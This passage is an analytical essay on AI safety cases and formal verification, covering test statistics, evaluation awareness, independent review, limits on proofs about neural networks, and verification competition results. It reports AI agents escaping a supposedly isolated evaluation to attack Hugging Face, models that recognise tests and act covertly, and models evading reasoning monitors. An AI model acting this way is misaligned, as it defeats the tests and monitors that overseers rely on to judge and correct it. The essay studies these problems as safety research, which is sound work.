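In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating AI agents in an environment that it thought was isolated. While trying to complete a task, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any argument that the evaluation was safe because the agents couldn't reach other companies' computers depended on a false assumption. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

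The incident also supports a criticism Feakins and colleagues had made that March, that most safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test in which nothing goes wrong is only part of the evidence. Traditional safety cases therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. A safety case that OpenAI wrote just before releasing its model would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

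In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

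Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should train models in ways that don't reward cheating, contain them securely, and monitor what they do. For example, a monitor should be able to pause a training run automatically, and developers should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, and the reasoning would no longer help a monitor detect bad intentions.

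By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring. This applies graded confidence sensibly, because the model gets more freedom only as the evidence about it improves. But OpenAI itself judges whether the evidence is good enough, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

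### What a clean test record can prove

Much of the evidence in these safety cases comes from tests. Suppose that a system has the same chance $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians look for the $p$ at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

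$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Three million clean trials support the claim that the rate is below one in a million. If people use the system a billion times, a rate of one in a million would still mean about 1,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

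A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The developer can't restore the old bound by fixing the fault and keeping the earlier successes, because the repaired system is a different system. Strictly speaking, the developer should restart the count unless they can show that the repair changed nothing else. This is especially hard with a neural network, since further training can affect behaviour unrelated to the fault.

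Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained what this means for safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered programs, such as flight controls, that may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

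Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. An airline could run two programs side by side, test each separately and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail at once. This works only if the failures are independent. But programmers who work separately often make similar mistakes, and showing that two programs almost never fail together would take about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails. The two safeguards around the coding agent raise the same difficulty.

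Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run millions of short trials cheaply. This helps with frequent, minor failures but not with catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. If people used the system a billion times a year, each use could have at most a one in $10^{16}$ chance of causing the catastrophe, and the developer would need about $3 \times 10^{16}$ clean trials to show this. At a million trials per second, that would take roughly 950 years.

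So for the worst outcomes, a developer can't get the required confidence from testing alone. It needs other reasons to think the system is safe, such as limits on what the system can reach, and it needs to know how strong those reasons are. If it has none, then under the graded standard it shouldn't release the system, and Dalrymple and colleagues would agree.

### When the tests don't resemble use

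The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Suppose 1 use in 1,000 is of a kind the tests didn't include, and the system might always fail in those cases. After three million clean trials, the overall failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A billion uses could then produce about a million failures instead of 1,000. Another three million tests of the same kind would hardly reduce the possible number of failures.

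Makers of conventional systems have this problem too, but they can often limit how people use their products. An aircraft, for example, has a maximum weight and a list of approved routes and weather conditions. People use a general-purpose AI model for whatever they like and keep connecting it to new tools. Some deliberately look for requests that the developer didn't test.

Developers can reduce the gap by sampling from real use, starting with a limited release and widening it later. This works well for common, reversible failures, but less well for an AI that might do serious harm only when it has an unusual opportunity, because a limited release may never give it one.

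### When the system can recognise a test

An ordinary machine usually can't detect when it is being tested. But Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed, and more tests of the same kind would only have produced more false evidence. A language model could end up behaving similarly without anybody planning it.

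In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

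In the same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to its task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests, so the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

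The problem seems worse in newer models. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it. If so, the share of transcripts in which a model comments on being tested is only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test.

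A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly reduce the value of a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of three million clean trials, only 30,000 provide any evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Even this bound holds only if the developer knows how often the model recognises tests and those 30,000 trials resemble real use.

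Unnoticed failures have the same effect. If graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles. For a property such as honesty, graders may not know what share they catch, because a successful lie looks like a true answer.

OpenAI's September guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. Another approach is to study behaviour outside tests. In November, Apollo agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

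1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A model that recognises tests could make the second claim look true when it isn't. The other three claims draw on different evidence, so the four together make a stronger case than another round of testing would. But if the models are getting better at evading monitors, the fourth claim becomes harder to defend. The third does too, because OpenAI's staff might miss a well-hidden attempt.

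### Motivated reasoning

The developer writes the safety case and wants it to conclude that the system is safe. It can choose which tests to report, which assumptions to treat as obvious and how to word a doubtful conclusion. Safety engineers call documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that they should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

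Inadequate safety cases have contributed to deaths in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

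Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they work. Such evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and because companies that write careful safety cases may also be careful in other ways.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks the danger of motivated reasoning is especially great for AI. He considers a policy under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so he expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

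Supporters of safety cases mainly reply by pointing to independent review and to defeaters that the developer states in advance. A reviewer who doesn't profit from the release has less reason to overlook a weak argument. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Review helps only if the reviewers see enough of the evidence and can say what they find.

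Their access varies a good deal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. It found that the report mostly presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

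Reviewers who see only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but they can't easily tell what the developer left out. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo goes further by placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

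A developer can also state defeaters in advance. If it writes before testing that its safety case will lapse when a model recognises more than a certain share of tests, it can't easily decide afterwards that a higher share is acceptable. Anthropic's list of limitations does this only in part, since its statement that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" gives no figure at which the conclusion would change. OpenAI's stopping levels come closer, provided that the company publishes them and somebody else can check whether a model has crossed them.

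Companies sometimes act against their short-term commercial interests. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI made those decisions itself after a very public failure, so they don't show that an outside reviewer could have stopped a release the company still wanted.

Westover raises another objection, which better reviewers wouldn't resolve. Even a perfect judgement about whether a model is safe to release would not stop thieves from stealing it, or the methods behind it, from a company with poor security. Waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous is also like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He would rather limit AI research now, while people develop a better science of risk assessment. This is an argument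 against using safety cases as the only limit on AI development. A government could still require a convincing safety case before each release, while also setting security standards and limiting how fast companies build the next model.

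## Whether proofs can reach trained neural networks

A proof could be the most valuable evidence in a safety case, because it covers inputs that no tester thought of. A developer needs such a proof for only one system. Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out these proofs for capable AI systems. The theorems they cite are correct, but most of them concern a procedure that has to work for every possible system.

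### Every program, or one program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

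Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI safety. Suppose that a checker could read any program and correctly determine whether it would ever harm people. Anyone could then use it to solve Turing's problem:

1. Choose any harmless program P.
2. Write a program Q that runs P and, if P stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker whether Q will ever do harm.

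Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program does harm. Let Q be a program that runs another program, P, and does harm if and only if P stops. We could then use the checker's answer about Q to determine whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P, so no such checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI, because it would be general enough to run any program.

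Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs so that their properties are easier to prove.

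CSER was too optimistic in adding that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Consider a program that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have tried since the 1930s to prove that it stops for every starting number, and nobody has succeeded. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof, but nothing guarantees that people will find one. Proving that a trained network has a property we want could be just as hard.

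CSER also replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Today's coding agents write and run programs, so this reply no longer works as it stands. But a developer can choose a property that doesn't depend on what those programs do. The gatekeeper in the earlier example refuses every deletion outside the project folder, whichever program requests it, so a proof about the gatekeeper covers even programs that nobody could analyse.

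*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a related argument to show that no AI can be safe, trusted and as capable as people at everything. An AI counts as safe here if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as an AGI only if it has some chance of solving any problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

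Suppose an AI judges whether programs stop, and a program G asks it about G itself. G runs for ever if the AI answers "it stops", and stops if the AI gives any other answer or none. A safe AI can't answer "it stops", since that would make its answer false. So G stops, and anyone who accepts that the AI is safe can prove this in a few lines. The AI can never give the right answer, so it is not an AGI by their definition.

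This failure is very mild, because the AI gives no answer to a question built from its own code but could still design bridges or run a power grid. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that more practical definitions may avoid the conflict. Their theorem also doesn't stop anyone from proving that the AI is safe, since the argument assumes that people have already accepted that it is.

### Sound, complete and fast

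Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a March preprint, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once if a property has to hold over an unlimited range of inputs. A complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Some faster methods are sound but fail to certify many good systems. A procedure that certifies everything is fast and never rejects a good system, but it is useless because it also certifies bad ones. A developer can often do without completeness, because a good system that the verifier rejects may pass after a redesign.

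One of Agarwal's two arguments is about computing time. It applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation, and a result about the difficulty of verification to ordinary networks. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. Only the result about difficulty applies to them.

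The other argument is that test results may not be enough evidence to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one. Agarwal imagines an AI with a single setting $\theta$, which outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than $\theta$. The AI counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. An AI with $\theta = 0.04$ is therefore aligned and one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not, but they behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tries many inputs but none in that gap can't tell them apart. Any $n$ test inputs leave a gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide somewhere between 0 and 1.

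This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But a verifier for neural networks can also read the weights. In this example, it could compare $\theta$ with 0.05 and instantly give the right answer every time. Agarwal's proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs, so it doesn't apply to verifiers that analyse the network itself.

Agarwal also ran an experiment in which a network with 32 hidden units was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both of its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method certified up to 49 per cent of that region but failed at 64 per cent, and for the whole region it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the theorem, but it shows a weakness of one fast method rather than a limit on all methods. Dividing the region into smaller boxes might have certified more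 of it. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may not have held everywhere.

### Whether every safe system has a proof

Omohundro is much more hopeful, concluding from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow, and a statement can be true of the system people have built without being true in all of those situations.

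Suppose a program searches one by one through everything that follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, and opens a dangerous valve if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the valve will never open. But proving that it never opens would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. So if the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but those axioms can't prove it. Adding another axiom would help with this program, but not with a similar program that searched everything that follows from the larger set.

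That program needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Omohundro is right that a proof exists for a finite machine if the axioms fully describe it, because one could in principle follow the machine through every state it can reach. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ possible states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write out a proof that went through them all. A shorter proof may exist, since mathematicians often cover infinitely many cases in a few lines, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee one.

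### How a verifier analyses a network

Most of the networks that people have verified are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Consider a network with two of them, whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1. The second also outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units to output 1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

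The verifier can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second ReLU outputs zero and the total is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the total is $x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

A cleverer method gets the same answer without splitting. Write $d$ for $x_1 - x_2$. As long as $d$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ is never above the straight line $(d+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$ is never above $(-d+1)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

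$$\frac{d+1}{2} + \frac{-d+1}{2} = 1$$

The method works because it accounts for both units' dependence on the same $d$. Many verifiers do this with shapes called zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance in each of several directions. Quantities that depend on the same directions stay linked, as $d$ and $-d$ do here.

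In a deep network the straight lines usually fit less well, and the error grows from layer to layer. The best verifiers therefore combine the methods by computing bounds with straight lines, splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose, and computing new bounds for each part. With $n$ units that could each be on or off, there may be $2^n$ parts. The later layers of a real network mix pairs like the one above together, so the verifier can't treat each pair by itself, as it could if the network only added them up.

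### Why it can take so long

Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as a large family of problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly but know no method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino shows the connection. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how he turned logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, one has to make a list of conditions true together by choosing which variables are true. Take the condition "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU can represent it as

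$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - (1 - b) - c)$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The whole network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

NP-completeness is about the worst case. Several verifiers in the 2026 contest solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which have up to 100 variables each. The *Reluplex* researchers also avoided most of the cases in practice by having the verifier split on a unit only when it has to. They tested this on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks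 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner took about two seconds for many of them.

Proving that a network is safe may also be harder than showing that it is unsafe. One bad input is enough to show that a network violates a property, and anyone can check it by running the network. But if most complexity theorists are right, then in any proof system, some networks that have a property will have only impractically long proofs of it.

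So the complexity results give a developer reason to expect trouble, but not to stop trying to verify a particular network. The most common compromise is to give up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers usually do this to cope with large networks. An incomplete verifier may fail to find a proof even when the network has the property.

### What verifiers can prove now

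In the main part of the 2026 contest, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or about 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The 94 per cent isn't a success rate for neural networks in general, because the people who proposed the questions chose many of them to suit what verifiers can do within a few minutes. The winner's results on some of the sets give a better idea of what is possible:

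| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 200 |
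| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a picture don't change its label | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't cause a wrong label | 18 | 0 | 18 |

VGGNet-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but α,β-CROWN proved every property in the set. Some of the properties allow only one pixel to change, which presumably means that most of the network's units stay on or stay off, leaving the verifier few cases to check separately. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, and the range of inputs matters at least as much.

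The sentence classifiers come closest to the properties that worry people about chatbots. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

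A proof of this kind doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot then answers honestly. The property was false for 61 per cent of the boxes, although the counterexample the verifier found in each may not correspond to any real sentence.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The vision transformers tested have only two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by another that is easier to analyse. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN could prove the property for only 123 of the 200 pictures.

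The tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported that it had proved all 200. This could be a real advance or a bug, and the contest can't show which. Under its rules, a claim that a property holds stands unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the proposers had already removed most of the pictures with easily found counterexamples. Elsewhere in the contest, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. They also counted one of the winner's as incorrect, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

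### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, did this with six image classifiers. One of them had to correctly label small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries, even if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. It labelled 83.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66.0 per cent of pictures Kaulen could prove that no such change would make the label wrong. When he allowed changes of up to 8, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

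Ordinary classifiers label well over 95 per cent of such pictures correctly, so getting proofs about very small changes meant using much less accurate networks. Verification was still slow, with 2,994 of the 60,000 checks on the six networks hitting a limit of 1,000 seconds.

The drawbacks could be greater for language models. One way to make a network provable is to cap how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such caps become too pessimistic when combined across many layers. They also prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a transformer needs to follow an exact procedure. A company might accept these limits in a small component that guards something important, but would be reluctant to accept them in its main product.

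### The distance to frontier models

Some leading open models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Their set of possible inputs is also much less orderly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of just 20 pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only run the model on inputs might have to try them all. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this, but it still needs a compact description of the texts the proof should cover.

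"Slightly different" has a simple numerical meaning for pictures, but nobody has a similar definition of "means the same thing in other words" for text. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still lack adequate mathematical models of text and changes in its meaning, and the main verification methods still work only on small networks. The same work predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for properties as narrow as those in the contest.

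Researchers have begun to apply these methods to real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The researchers wanted to show that the model's choice of the next word-piece would stay the same if the numbers representing its input changed slightly. Their method estimates how much the output could change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of cases at one setting, but some of the method's certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the errors they could find and reduced the certified share to 40 per cent.

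This is encouraging as engineering, but it isn't a proof. The researchers trust the factor of 2 because they checked 450 cases, across GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found no errors. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7 per cent, assuming the search would have found any error that was there.

### When the computer rounds its numbers

A correct proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it, because computers round numbers. Take a network that adds 100 million to its input and then subtracts 100 million. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so a verifier could prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever the input is between 0.5 and 1. But in the 32-bit format that many networks use, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds the sum back to 100 million and outputs 0 for every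 input in that range.

If the computer combined the two large numbers first, it would get the right answer. The order of the steps can differ between machines, and Szász and colleagues exploited such differences in their adversarial networks. Ordinary networks also have the problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched for and found inputs to an ordinary image classifier on which a supposedly exact verifier's claim was false.

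Rounding also causes trouble for the contest's organisers when they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the rules of the question by a tiny amount. But a property can hold exactly and fail under slightly looser rules, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and the organisers might have to count both as right. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. An output within 0.0001 of violating the property still earned points but no longer counted as evidence that another tool was wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that some borderline cases could still come out differently on another machine.

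This problem is easier to fix than most of the others. A verifier can round every bound in the cautious direction, and the developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the contest, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A developer can also prove a stronger result than necessary. If the output has to be at least 0.5, a proof that it is at least 0.6 in exact arithmetic is enough if rounding can't change the output by more than 0.1. Someone then has to establish that limit for the machine in question, which is harder for a large model that runs on many chips at once.

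### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to skip most of the cases a general verifier would have to consider. In the small example above, anyone who notices that the network computes the distance between its two inputs can see that the output is at most 1. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

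They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The most direct proof is to run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it would be impractical for a network with many more possible inputs.

The researchers found that the networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can therefore group the lists by their largest number and a few other features, then show for each group that the largest number outweighs the others even in the worst case. This proves a lower limit on the network's accuracy.

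Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs and checked that the approach carried over to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter limit. The main obstacle was that parts of the weights looked like random noise. A short proof can't account for every detail of the noise, so it has to assume the worst case, in which all the small errors add up.

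Suppose that 100 such errors could each shift the output by 0.01 up or down, and that the network gives the right answer as long as the total upward shift stays below 0.5. In the worst case the total is 1, so the proof fails. If the directions were independent and random, the total would reach 0.5 only about three times in ten million.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a harder task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The researchers' proofs ran three times as fast as trying every input and showed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of how such networks work had not led to any useful lower bound on accuracy.

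A threefold saving on a task this small has no practical value. The proofs are more useful as a test of explanations, because an explanation that leaves out something important won't yield a good limit. They establish an average accuracy over a known set of inputs. To guard against a rare catastrophe, a developer would need a limit very close to 100 per cent, and noise makes such a limit hard to prove.

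### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, responds to this difficulty by giving up certainty. Its founder Paul Christiano, with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, set out the approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated, and revise the estimate when they notice a connection. ARC wants to make this practice systematic. It uses "heuristic argument" to mean a description of the connections that matter, which a fixed procedure turns into an estimate.

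For the 100 small errors, the first estimate of the chance that the total reaches 0.5 would be three in ten million. If someone then notices that the errors come in 25 groups of four, and that the four errors in a group always go the same way, the estimate rises to about 7 in 1,000. That single observation changes the estimate more than 20,000-fold, whereas a correct proof remains correct whatever anyone notices later.

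ARC hopes that such arguments could estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in any test. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried some early methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each would produce a particular word-piece when given random text. The true frequencies were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

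One approach searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them on purpose. The other, which is closer to a heuristic argument, looks at how the network's internal values vary on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the output. Both did better than running the model on random text, but the search did best. This was disappointing for ARC's approach, though a search would not help with a model that misbehaves only in response to a signal nobody can find or forge.

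ARC has since adopted the demanding standard that its methods should estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 Hilton released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge for anyone who claims to understand how networks work. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC's researchers could explain the smallest networks well, but could only partly explain this one.

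If the method eventually works on large models, it will supply evidence for a safety case rather than a guarantee. Its reliability would depend on how well people had searched for connections. The quality of the search would be hardest to judge for a deceptive model, because its ordinary behaviour might give nobody a reason to look for the connection that mattered most.

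## Proofs about what an AI produces

A developer who can't prove anything useful about a large model may still be able to check what the model produces. Carlsmith uses factoring as an example. Suppose someone asks an AI which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, and it answers 89 and 97. The person can check this in a minute by multiplying them. Carlsmith offers this as a candidate for purely output-focused checking, since the answer is right whether the AI worked it out, guessed it, or is hostile and far cleverer than the person checking.

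If an AI writes a program and claims that the program never writes outside its own memory, nobody can confirm this by trying a few inputs. But the AI could supply a formal proof with the program, and a computer can check the proof quickly even if the AI took weeks to find it.

The guaranteed safe AI design extends this idea to an AI's actions, so it needs a world model. Programs and mathematical proofs are easier to verify, because much of what people want from them doesn't depend on how the outside world reacts.

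### Programs that come with proofs

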